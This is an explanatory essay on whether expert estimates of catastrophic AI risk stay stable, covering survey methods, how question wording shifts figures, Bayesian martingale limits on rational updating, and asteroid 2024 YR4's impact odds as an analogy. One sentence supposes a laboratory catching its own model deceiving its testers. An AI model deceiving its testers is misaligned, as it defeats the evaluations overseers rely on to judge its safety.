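# How Stable Are Expert Estimates of Catastrophic AI Risk Over Time?

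## What the estimates measure and what it means for them to be stable

Catastrophic AI risk is the probability that artificial intelligence causes harm on a stated scale by a stated date. Some estimates are for human extinction, others for the death of a tenth of humanity, and others for humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. AI researchers, company executives and professional forecasters have all published estimates, which range from about 0.1% to more than 50%. An estimate is stable if the same people, or people like them, give nearly the same number when asked the same question later.

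In informal discussion, such a number is usually called p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the term as shorthand for a best guess at the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. People use it for quite different things, as three figures in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* illustrate. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher, has given 10% to 20% for extinction, with no time frame. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Amodei's number is the largest, but Hubinger's may be the most alarming because it covers only extinction and only the next ten years.

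### Probabilities for an event that can happen only once

An insurer can compute the chance that a house burns down, because millions of houses stand and some burn every year. Nobody can count past extinctions by AI. A figure of 5% for that event is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person expects it. A comparison of bets gives the number a definite meaning. Suppose a person can win the same prize in either of two ways, if the event happens or if a ball drawn blind from an urn of 100 turns out to be red. If the person is indifferent between the two bets when the urn holds five red balls, the person's probability for the event is 5%. (With extinction the winner could not collect, so the comparison has to stay imaginary.)

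Axios adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. This is true in that no body of data yields the number, but some guesses may still be better than others. Over many forecasts, anyone can check a person's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 5%, about one in twenty occurs. This check works for elections and quarterly sales but not for extinction, because there is only one case and nobody would be left to score it. Outsiders therefore have to judge these estimates by indirect signs, and one of the few available is how and why the numbers change.

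### How researchers collect the numbers

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists when there is too little data to calculate them. The simplest version is a questionnaire. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. They reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and in a peer-reviewed version in 2025. Respondents answered alone, without seeing one another's reasoning. The researchers randomly assigned people different versions of some questions to test whether phrasing affected the answers.

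Other procedures let experts respond to each other. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read their peers' ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) took 272 experts through three such rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of status and conformity, and repetition is meant to remove disagreements that come only from misread definitions. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, as Hadshar describes it, 169 forecasters worked through four stages over four months, with incentives to be accurate and to write persuasive reasons. They included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts.

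The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts. For a quantity such as electricity use, each panelist gives a middle forecast and often also a 25th and a 75th percentile, the values they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. For an event that either happens or does not, each panelist gives a single probability.

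### Median and mean

A survey's headline figure can depend on whether it is the median or the mean. In one question of the 2023 survey, respondents estimated how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

Both figures are correct. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are listed in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of people. The two differ when a few answers are much higher or lower than the rest. Five people who answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60% have a median of 5% and a mean of 15.6%, mostly because of the 60% answer. The survey answers were skewed in the same way. The middle half of them spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the respondents answered 19% or higher, and Grace and colleagues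 found that 47% of those who saw this wording gave at least 10%.

If one knew that a single respondent was right but had no idea which, the mean would be the right probability to adopt. The median is less affected by careless or extreme answers, but also by real changes of mind: if the most worried of the five people above drops from 60% to 30%, the mean falls from 15.6% to 9.6% and the median stays at 5%. Something similar happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys on a question about "extremely bad" outcomes, where the mean fell from 14% to 9% while the median stayed at 5%, so reporting only the median would have suggested that opinion had not changed.

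### Harm and horizon

An estimate depends as much on the harm and the date specified in the question as on the opinions of the people answering. Some of the estimates in the table below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a report on the LEAP survey of May and June 2026.

| Respondents | Harm | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |
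| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | The same | Next 100 years | 5% (median) |
| Delphi experts (Saeri and colleagues) | For example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, from dangerous AI capabilities | 5 years | 21.5% (mean) |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from an AI-driven event | End of 2050 | 62% (median) |
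| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of people die within a five-year period, if AI progress is rapid | 2050 | 5% (median) |

The last two rows come from the same panel in the same weeks, and the figures differ by a factor of twelve because they describe different events, not because anyone changed their mind. Either event could fairly be called a catastrophe. The Delphi threshold is also far from extinction, since a purely financial loss can meet it without any deaths. Even the extinction wording also covers permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an account of the 2023 survey's methods by the group that ran it, says that nobody knows how much of the 5% belongs to literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote in other outcomes.

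The period a question covers can change a comparison just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports final medians of 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics for an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including major falls in population and very low well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. The ratio between the groups' medians was therefore more than 160 on the first question and about 1.3 on the second. The groups disagreed much more about when and how badly things would go wrong than about whether they would.

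An estimate of the risk by a fixed date can also fall just because time passes. Suppose a person in 2026 gives a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and assumes a constant hazard rate (the probability per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet). After ten years without extinction, 64 years remain, and the same hazard rate implies about 4.3%. The estimate has dropped even though the person thinks each coming year is exactly as dangerous as before. A question about "the next 100 years" avoids this effect because the period it covers stays the same length.

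Many questions are also conditional. LEAP's experts gave a median of 2% for an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. An overall estimate also depends on how likely each pace of progress is. A forecaster who accepted both figures, considered only these two futures for simplicity, and gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance would have an overall estimate of 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. If the forecaster later raised that chance to one in two, the overall estimate would rise to 6%, even with no change in how dangerous they thought either future would be.

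### What can be stable, and in what units

The claim that expert opinion has held steady may refer to one person's estimate, a group's median or the spread between people. One of these can change while the others do not. For example, if three forecasters estimate the risk at 1%, 5% and 20%, and the first and last swap estimates over a year, two people have revised by a factor of twenty, but the median and the spread are unchanged.

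The spread deserves attention of its own, since it is large. Murphy and colleagues divided the total variation in LEAP's forecasts into the uncertainty that each expert expresses and the disagreement between experts. The standard identity for such a division is

total variance = average variance within a person + variance between people's central forecasts.

The two parts were almost equal, at 49% and 51%, across the questions that let forecasters express uncertainty. The median of a group like this can stay steady for years while its members continue to disagree with each other about as much as each is uncertain of their own estimate.

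A study can detect individual revisions only if it asks the same people again, as a panel does. LEAP is a panel, and its eighth wave repeated a first-wave question about AI's impact on society by 2040, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports. The surveys of AI researchers are repeated cross-sections, which draw new people each time. They can show whether a population's median has moved, but not who changed their mind, and part of any movement comes from chance differences in who was sampled. In 2022 only 149 people answered the extinction question described above. Their answers varied widely, so the mean of 15.7% had a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The rise to 16.2% in 2023 is much too small to distinguish from chance.

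The size of a revision also depends on the units. In the collaboration between worried experts and sceptics, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% over eight weeks, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In percentage points, the first change is 250 times as large as the second. Dividing the later estimate by the earlier one gives a revision factor of 0.8 for the worried group and 1.2 for the sceptics, so by this measure the changes are about the same size in opposite directions.

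Expected deaths rise in proportion to the change in percentage points. With eight billion people alive, five points of extinction risk correspond to 400 million expected deaths, and 0.02 points to 1.6 million. When estimates are small, the factor by which an estimate changes is a better guide to how far someone's thinking has moved. An estimate of 0.1% can fall by at most 0.1 points, but it can still fall a thousandfold. Near certainty, the factor understates the change. A move from 98% to 99% is a factor of only about 1.01, although it halves the chance of avoiding extinction.

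### Four causes of change

Sometimes an estimate changes because someone has measured a thing more closely, even though the thing itself has stayed the same. For example, a traveller who thinks there is a 30% chance that a suitcase is over the airline's weight limit will move close to 0% or 100% after weighing it.

An estimate can also change when someone reanalyzes the same evidence. For example, a hiker expects to be back before dark, then looks at the map again over lunch and notices that the return leg is all uphill. The first estimate was based on a worse reading of the same map.

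In other cases the hazard itself changes. A driver's chance of skidding rises when the road freezes and falls once the road has been gritted, so an earlier and a later estimate may both have been right when they were made. This matters a great deal for AI because people can act on the danger. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for each estimate under two scenarios, one in which the world carries on as usual and one with pragmatic mitigations. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in the first scenario, but only five in the second. If the mitigations arrive and the estimates fall, that will not show that the original estimates were too high.

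Finally, estimates may change because the question or the respondents have changed. For example, rain is more likely over a whole weekend than on Saturday alone, even if the forecast stays the same. Such changes, however large, provide no information about the danger.

Published figures alone seldom show why two estimates differ. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, the question included an added qualifier, and people picked from ranges instead of writing a number. AI had also advanced for more than two years between the surveys. That progress could have provided new evidence, increased the hazard or both, but the two medians alone are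 not enough to separate its effect from those of the changes in question and respondents.

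## How much a rational estimate should be expected to move

New evidence should change an estimate of catastrophic AI risk, so movement from year to year is not in itself a sign of poor judgement. But under probability theory, people who reason consistently cannot expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, and how much movement they should expect depends on how much of their uncertainty the coming evidence will remove. If someone gives 5% this year and 20% next year, these limits help us judge whether they received surprising news or had neglected something they already knew, although they cannot tell us whether 5% was right.

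### Why the expected change is zero

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and a large safety study will report its results next year. The forecaster thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the results will be bad, in which case the estimate would go up to 13%. By the law of total probability, today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates that would follow each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

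P(extinction) = P(bad) × P(extinction | bad) + P(good) × P(extinction | good).

Suppose a forecaster's estimate is 5% today, with a 20% chance of bad results that would raise it to 13%. Good results must then lower it to 3%, because 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%. A forecaster who would stay at 5% after good results has made a mistake, because the weighted average would then be 6.6%, which should be the estimate today.

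The same argument works for any number of possible results. A rational person's successive probabilities for an event form a martingale, which is a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. The expected value is based on the person's own probabilities for each result.

The direction of the next change can still be quite predictable. The forecaster in the example is 80% sure that the estimate will fall by two points, but the expected change is zero because there is a 20% chance that it will rise by eight.

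### Movement and uncertainty

The martingale property also fixes how much movement to expect. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define belief movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability over a period. They define uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and shrinks to zero at 0% and 100%. For a person who starts at p₀ and arrives at pₙ after n revisions, they prove that

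E[sum of squared changes] = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[pₙ(1 − pₙ)].

The left side is the movement the person should expect. On the right, the first term is their current uncertainty, and the second is the uncertainty they expect to have at the end. A rational person's estimate therefore moves, on average, only as much as their uncertainty falls.

The proof is short. For a single revision from p to p′, algebra gives

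(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The person already knows p, and the expected value of p′ is p, so the right side averages zero. Adding up all the revisions gives the theorem, which holds whatever the evidence is and whether it arrives gradually or all at once.

In the safety study example, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Expected movement is 0.2 × 0.08² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.0016. Uncertainty falls from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to an average of 0.0459, which is also a change of 0.0016.

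If the forecaster will eventually learn the answer for certain, a 5% estimate should produce total movement of 0.0475, measured as the sum of squared changes. Successive changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so this expected sum equals the expected square of the net change. Its square root gives a typical net change of about 22 percentage points. If the evidence removes a tenth of the uncertainty, expected movement is 0.00475 and the typical net change is about 7 points.

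The 7-point figure is a root-mean-square average, so it doesn't imply that an estimate of 5% could fall by 7 points. When the estimate is small, the possible changes behind that average are lopsided. For example, an estimate of 5% could have a 90% chance of falling to 2.7% and a 10% chance of rising to 25.7%. Most people in this position would see their estimate fall by nearly half, and a few would see it multiply by five.

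The theorem does not specify how fast the uncertainty will shrink. If it shrank by equal amounts every year from 2026 to 2100, a 5% estimate would typically change by about 2.5 points a year. Even important news may remove little of the uncertainty. The earlier forecaster had an overall estimate of 4% and saw a one-in-four chance of rapid AI progress. Learning the pace for certain would move the estimate to 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is not, but the expected movement is only 0.0012, about 3% of the forecaster's uncertainty, because nearly all of that uncertainty is about what would happen at a given pace.

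### How likely a small estimate is to become a large one

The chance that a rational estimate ever rises from p₀ to a higher value q is at most p₀/q. A 5% estimate should therefore reach 50% no more than one time in ten.

Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a 5% chance in each of 1,000 separate cases. The event happens in about 50 of them. The forecaster's estimate can later reach 50% in at most about 100 cases, because the event has to happen in about half of the cases that reach 50%. If 150 cases reached 50%, the event would have to happen in about 75 of them, but it happens in only about 50 of the 1,000.

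In the general proof, we follow each estimate until it first reaches q, then stop. By the martingale property, the average of the estimates when we stop is still p₀. Paths that reach q contribute at least q times their probability to this average, and the others contribute at least zero. So q times the probability of reaching q cannot exceed p₀.

If the truth eventually comes out, a rational 5% estimate has between a 5% and a 10% chance of reaching at least 50% at some point. The chance is at least 5% because the estimate must rise to 100% whenever the event happens. It is closer to 10% if warning signs build up gradually, and closer to 5% if the event comes without warning.

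A person should give at most a 50% chance to their estimate ever doubling and at most a 10% chance to it ever rising tenfold. Falls have no comparable limit. Applying the same bound to the chance that the event does *not* happen allows up to a 95% chance that a 5% estimate will shrink tenfold. Small estimates should usually get smaller, since most of them concern things that will not happen.

This limits the worried experts more loosely than the sceptics described earlier. Their final median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%, respectively. Someone at 20% can consistently think it likely, with a probability of up to 80%, that they will someday come down to 0.12%, while someone at 0.12% must be at least 99.4% sure of never reaching 20%.

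### Drift in the worlds that survive

If the hazard rate is constant, an estimate for a fixed date falls as uneventful years pass. An estimate of 10% in 2026 for extinction by 2100 becomes about 8.7% in 2036, because 64 of the 74 years remain and the chance of surviving them is 0.9 raised to the power 64/74, or about 0.913.

This predictable decline is consistent with the martingale property, because there is also a 1.4% chance that extinction happens within the first ten years and raises the probability to 100%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 10%. But we only see estimates from worlds that survived, since nobody would be left to record the 100%, and in those worlds perfectly rational estimates of extinction risk drift downwards. Here the drift is a little over one percentage point in ten years, which can explain a revision factor of 0.87 but not one of 0.1.

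The fall is steeper for a person who is unsure whether the danger exists at all, because each quiet year is also evidence that it does not. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) work through such a case in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. A letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and if it is there, it is equally likely to be in any drawer. After someone has found i drawers empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk is 0.8(8 − i)/(8 − 0.8i).

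| Drawers found empty | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

The overall chance falls with every empty drawer, while the chance for the next drawer goes up. A similar thing can happen with a forecast for 2100. If a person believes that a catastrophe, should there be one, is equally likely in any remaining year, their overall estimate falls with time even as the risk they assign to the coming year slowly rises. (From a 10% start the rise is tiny, from 0.135% to 0.137% in ten years.)

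### Expecting to become more worried

Many people have become more worried about AI each time a more capable system came out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this is often a mistake, because the improvement was predictable. Someone who expects powerful AI by 2030, and expects to be frightened when they see it, should already include most of that fear in their estimate of the risk. Carlsmith thinks people fail to do this because a distant danger feels abstract, so they react only when it is in front of them, even though they agreed it was coming.

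Carlsmith's own estimates are the main example. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% if such AI is built. On reflection, he expected to be considerably more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant if he were facing machines that outdo humans at science, strategy and persuasion. Soon afterwards he more than doubled the 5%. By his original figures, the chance of his ever doing so should have been below 50%. He allows that new evidence may have justified the change, but suspects that the first number was too low.

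The argument depends on trusting one's later judgement. In Carlsmith's example, someone who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on board, but should not raise their estimate before leaving home. Carlsmith trusts his future self more on AI, because his future self will have seen more, but this is a judgement about a particular person and subject and does not follow from the mathematics. He also does not want consistency to delay a correction, so someone who discovers that last year's estimate was badly reasoned should move to the better one at once, however improbable the old estimate made such a move.

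Carlsmith also accepts that some people should expect to grow more worried, and he borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A boat is going down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. There will be a sign at the one-mile mark only if there is no waterfall. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passengers begin with an 8% chance of dying. Four times out of five they will pass the one-mile mark without seeing a sign, and their estimate will rise to 10%. Otherwise it will drop to zero. Many people similarly think that advanced AI is likely and will probably turn out fine, so each year in which progress does not stall should worry them a little more. Something similar happened with the asteroid 2024 YR4, whose odds of hitting Earth climbed to about 3% before further observations reduced them to almost zero.

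A slow trend in one direction can be rational for the same reason. Suppose a person believes that either researchers will find a reliable way to control advanced AI, at some date nobody can foresee, or a catastrophe will follow. Each year without a solution should raise that person's estimate of the risk slightly, and a solution would lower it sharply. Jumping straight to the end of the trend would ignore the chance of that sharp fall. In other cases, the trend is a mistake because the estimate has moved too far, not too slowly. If a person becomes more worried each time another colleague announces a change of mind, and the same paper persuaded all the colleagues, the person has counted one piece of evidence many times and should lower the estimate.

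The p₀/q bound means that a rise with an 80% chance of happening can multiply the estimate by at most 1/0.8 = 1.25, the same factor as the river passengers' rise from 8% to 10%. Someone whose estimate rose from 1% to 20% while AI progressed as they had expected cannot explain the change as this kind of predictable drift.

### Small steps or rare jumps

A given amount of expected movement can come in many small changes or a few large ones. Thomas Kwa argues for many small ones in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. Suppose an estimate starts at 50% and moves up or down one point at a time, with equal probability, until it reaches 0% or 100%. Total expected movement is 0.25 and each step contributes 0.01² = 0.0001, so reaching 0% or 100% takes 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five one-point changes a week. Kwa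 expects fewer because some of the movement will come in large jumps, but he thinks an ideal market price for AI doom would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

From a 5% start, the same calculation gives 475 steps. That is nearly one a week if they are spread evenly over ten years, or about one every eight weeks if they are spread evenly until 2100. When the starting point is low, the number of steps varies widely around the average. According to one reply to Kwa, an estimate of 1% needs 99 steps on average, but half the time the first step takes it to zero, where it stays.

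A more serious objection is that evidence about AI may arrive in a few large pieces. The number of steps needed to reach certainty falls with the square of their size, so a person who starts at 50% and moves ten points at a time needs only 25 steps on average. In the extreme case, a person gives a 50% chance of doom, spread evenly over the next ten years, and expects no evidence except the event itself. Their estimate then falls by about a tenth of a point in a typical week and makes a large move only if doom arrives. All these patterns satisfy the martingale property, which restricts only the average change, not the size of individual changes.

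Kwa and the critic who proposed the extreme case later published a joint statement. They agree that a forecast changes by one point in most weeks under some models but not others. They also agree that the extreme case almost never describes a well-informed forecaster, because clues arrive early, and that forecasts would still change often even if occasional ten-point jumps made up somewhat less than half of the variance. They note that superforecasters make many small updates, and that rounding these into fewer, larger ones makes their short-range forecasts worse. They do not advise anyone to aim for a one-point change each week. The evidence about superforecasters comes from questions that are resolved soon, so it gives weaker support for changing a forecast about 2100 often.

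If evidence comes in very small steps, a 5% estimate that eventually goes to zero accumulates movement of about 0.03. If the hazard is constant and the only evidence is that the catastrophe hasn't happened yet, the estimate accumulates almost none. Augenblick and Rabin prove the general point with the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. As the campaign is divided into more and more days, each with a smaller chance of a gaffe, the total movement on a winning path shrinks towards zero. An outsider therefore can't prove from a single steady series of estimates that an expert is ignoring evidence. Too much movement is easier to detect. A rational person who starts at 5% has at most a one-in-twenty chance of total movement above 0.95, and eleven moves between 5% and 35% would exceed that total.

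### How real forecasters and markets compare

Augenblick and Rabin tested three large collections of probabilities by dividing the average movement by the average reduction in uncertainty. Rational updating should give a ratio close to 1.

| Source of the probabilities | Number recorded | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting 291 geopolitical events | 593,218 | 1.20 |
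| FanGraphs, a website with a baseball algorithm | 926,083 | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a betting market, on sports matches | 7,422,530 | 1.05 |

The volunteers' estimates moved 20% more than they should have. People whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half, so overreacting seems to be a stable individual trait. The volunteers were paid to take part but not to be accurate, and AI experts may behave differently. Even if they behave the same way, the excess matters little for large revisions, because 20% more movement makes the typical change only about 10% bigger.

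Betfair's prices also moved too much, but most of the excess came from very small trades. Without those trades, the ratio fell to 1.01. USC CESR's *Movement and Uncertainty Resolution in Beliefs*, a summary of an earlier stage of the same research, reports that with the most rapid price changes excluded, prices moved too much at the start of matches and too little towards the end.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, attribute this pattern to how people judge the strength of evidence. People usually know which direction news should move their estimate but have only a rough idea of how far. They therefore treat most news as moderately strong, so they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In one experiment, 500 participants saw a card from one of two decks and guessed which deck it came from.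 They reacted to very weak clues as though the clues were twice as strong. The researchers' fitted curve implies that a clue that should move a person from 50% to 55% moves them to about 56.5%, while one that should move them to 90% moves them only to about 83%.

They found the same pattern among 500 basketball fans, who gave first-quarter baskets about 1.6 times the weight they deserved and fourth-quarter baskets less than two-thirds of the weight they deserved. They also found it in Betfair betting on about 260,000 sporting events and in S&P 500 options. Months before an option expired, daily news reduced uncertainty very little, yet the probabilities implied by the option's price kept moving back and forth. In the last two weeks before expiry, those probabilities moved no more than the evidence warranted, and sometimes less.

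A forecast about 2100 is much more like the price of an option with months to run than a bet on a match in its final minutes. If AI experts behave like the people in these studies, they will overreact to the week's news and underreact to any decisive result. This prediction may not apply to AI, though, because the explanation assumes that people can easily tell which way the evidence points, and with AI they often cannot. When a laboratory catches its own model deceiving its testers, for example, one expert may take this as proof of danger and another as proof that the tests work.

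Careless reporting can also look like overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a person's stated number varies randomly around their true belief with a standard deviation of σ, the expected movement between consecutive reports rises by 2σ². A standard deviation of two percentage points therefore adds 0.0008. By comparison, a 5% estimate should show 0.00064 of real movement a year if its uncertainty shrinks evenly until 2100. Imprecision could therefore produce more movement than learning in the reports of a person asked once a year.

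Other tests have the same weakness. *Martingale Score* (2025), a study of how language models reason, checks whether the level of an estimate predicts its next change. If updating is rational, the level should not predict the change. But an estimate that is too high because of noise will tend to fall next time, which looks like a correction of an earlier overreaction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies both tests to AI agents, finds that noise makes even a rational agent appear to overreact on both.

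### Why a group's median can drift

These results concern one person's beliefs, but a group's median can move predictably even if every member is rational. Suppose three experts each give 5%, and each will receive independent news like that in the safety-study example, with a one-in-five chance of raising their estimate to 13% and a four-in-five chance of lowering it to 3%. Each expert's expected estimate is still 5%. But the median will rise to 13% only if at least two of them get bad news, which has a 10.4% chance of happening. Otherwise it will fall to 3%, so its expected value is about 4.0%. With hundreds of experts, the median would almost certainly drop to 3%, while the mean would stay close to 5%.

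The mean avoids this problem, but it can still drift in a direction that some people expect. Each expert expects no change on average in their own estimate, but experts disagree about what evidence is likely to appear. Someone who thinks rapid AI progress is nearly certain, in a group whose other members think it unlikely, should expect the others to become more worried as the progress arrives. Whether the group's mean drifts depends on who is right about the evidence to come. An observer who thinks the whole group underestimates the pace of AI should expect its mean estimate to rise, even though every member is updating correctly.

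## How asteroid impact odds are revised by measurement

Space agencies publish the chance that a particular asteroid will hit Earth, and they revise it whenever telescopes record new positions. The asteroid's path is already set, so these estimates change almost entirely because of better measurement. The revisions show how much a sound estimate can change while the danger stays the same.

### From a few observations to a probability

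Astronomers first measure the asteroid's position against the background stars at several known times. *Frequently Asked Questions for Impact Risk Assessment*, a guide to NASA's monitoring system Sentry, explains that astronomers then adjust a trial path around the Sun until its predicted positions match the observed ones. Six numbers describe such a path, including its size, its tilt and the asteroid's position along it at a given moment.

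Every measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the data. Together, these orbits make up the uncertainty region. Software samples orbits from this region and calculates where each would put the asteroid years later. *NASA's Next Generation Asteroid Impact Monitoring System Goes Online*, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs Sentry, calls the sample points "virtual asteroids". The impact probability is the share of virtual asteroids that hit Earth, with more weight on orbits that fit the observations better.

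By the date of a possible impact, the virtual asteroids usually lie along a thin strip that can be millions of kilometres long. This is because a tiny error in the estimated time the asteroid takes to circle the Sun shifts its predicted position further ahead or behind with every orbit, while errors in other directions grow much less.

Plain sampling is slow when the odds are tiny, since a one-in-a-million chance produces, on average, only one hit per million virtual asteroids. *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment* (Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley, 2021) describes a faster method for a newer system, Sentry-II. The software adds an invented observation that the asteroid hits Earth, and looks for orbits that fit both this and the real observations. It then samples heavily around those orbits and corrects for the extra sampling. The system finds 99% of possible impacts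 with odds of about 3 in 10 million.

### Why the odds climb before they collapse

Suppose the strip is 1,280,000 km long, the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere in it, and Earth, which is about 12,800 km wide, lies somewhere inside. Earth covers 1% of the strip, so the impact probability is 1%. New observations then shorten the strip by a fifth. The probability rises to 1.25% if Earth is still inside and falls to zero if it isn't. There is an 80% chance that Earth will still be inside, so the expected probability after the update is 0.8 × 1.25% = 1%, as the martingale property requires.

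After five such rounds, any asteroid that could still hit Earth has an impact probability of about 3%. If astronomers start with 1,000 asteroids at 1% each, about 670 will have dropped to zero by then and about 330 will have risen to 3%. About ten of those 330 will eventually hit Earth and about 320 will miss, so the estimates of 1% for the full thousand and 3% for the remaining 330 are both correct.

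While the impact odds of a real asteroid were still rising, the biostatistician Thomas Lumley wrote in *Low-flying rocks* (2025) that they would most likely keep rising for a while and then drop to zero, both for the same reason. Each observation narrows the range of the asteroid's possible positions. The odds rise while Earth is still inside that range and drop to zero once Earth is outside it, which will probably happen because Earth is a small target.

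The public mostly hears about asteroids whose odds of impact have already risen. For a typical object on Sentry's list, the odds fall as observations come in. They rise for a long time only in the rarer cases where an impact is still possible when the orbit is fairly well known, so the famous cases make such rises look more common than they are.

### The case of 2024 YR4

An ATLAS survey telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that right after the discovery was announced, monitoring centres identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. The asteroid is about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. JPL put the odds of impact at about 0.1% at the end of December and 1.2% four weeks later. They peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest NASA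 had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger (NASA, *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025). Five days later they had fallen to 0.004%.

| Date in 2025 | Predicted distance from Earth | Uncertainty (three standard deviations) | JPL's impact probability | Bell-curve approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 7,000 km | ±1,605,000 km | 1.2% | 1.3% |
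| 6 February | 88,000 km | ±819,000 km | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 18 February | 123,000 km | ±458,000 km | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 19 February | 199,000 km | ±379,000 km | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 241,000 km | ±291,000 km | 0.28% | 0.3% |
| 23 February | 268,000 km | ±207,000 km | 0.004% | 0.005% |

The last column comes from a simple formula that nearly reproduces JPL's much more elaborate results. It treats the possible positions as a bell curve along a line, with its centre at the predicted distance d from Earth and a standard deviation of σ:

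P(impact) ≈ w / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−d² / 2σ²).

Here w is the width of the target, about 16,800 km. The target is roughly a third wider than Earth because Earth's gravity pulls in some asteroids that would otherwise miss.

A smaller σ raises the first factor in this formula, because Earth covers more of a narrower curve, but lowers the exponential factor, because the same distance from the centre equals more standard deviations. The first effect was stronger up to 18 February. The standard deviation shrank by a factor of 3.5 in three weeks, and Earth remained less than one standard deviation from the centre. By 23 February Earth was almost four standard deviations away, and the probability had fallen by a factor of nearly 800.

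On 27 January, the asteroid's best-fitting path ran almost straight into Earth, with a standard deviation of 535,000 km. Astronomers now expect it to pass about 278,000 km away, only about half a standard deviation from the January prediction. The January forecast of its position was a good one, and the fall in the impact probability from 1.2% to zero doesn't show that the earlier figures were mistaken.

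The Moon was also inside the uncertainty region, and the odds of a lunar impact kept rising after the odds for Earth had fallen sharply. NASA put the lunar odds at 0.8% on 19 February, 1% a day later and 1.7% by the end of the month. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026) reports odds of 4.3% by May 2025, when the asteroid was about to fade from view until 2028.

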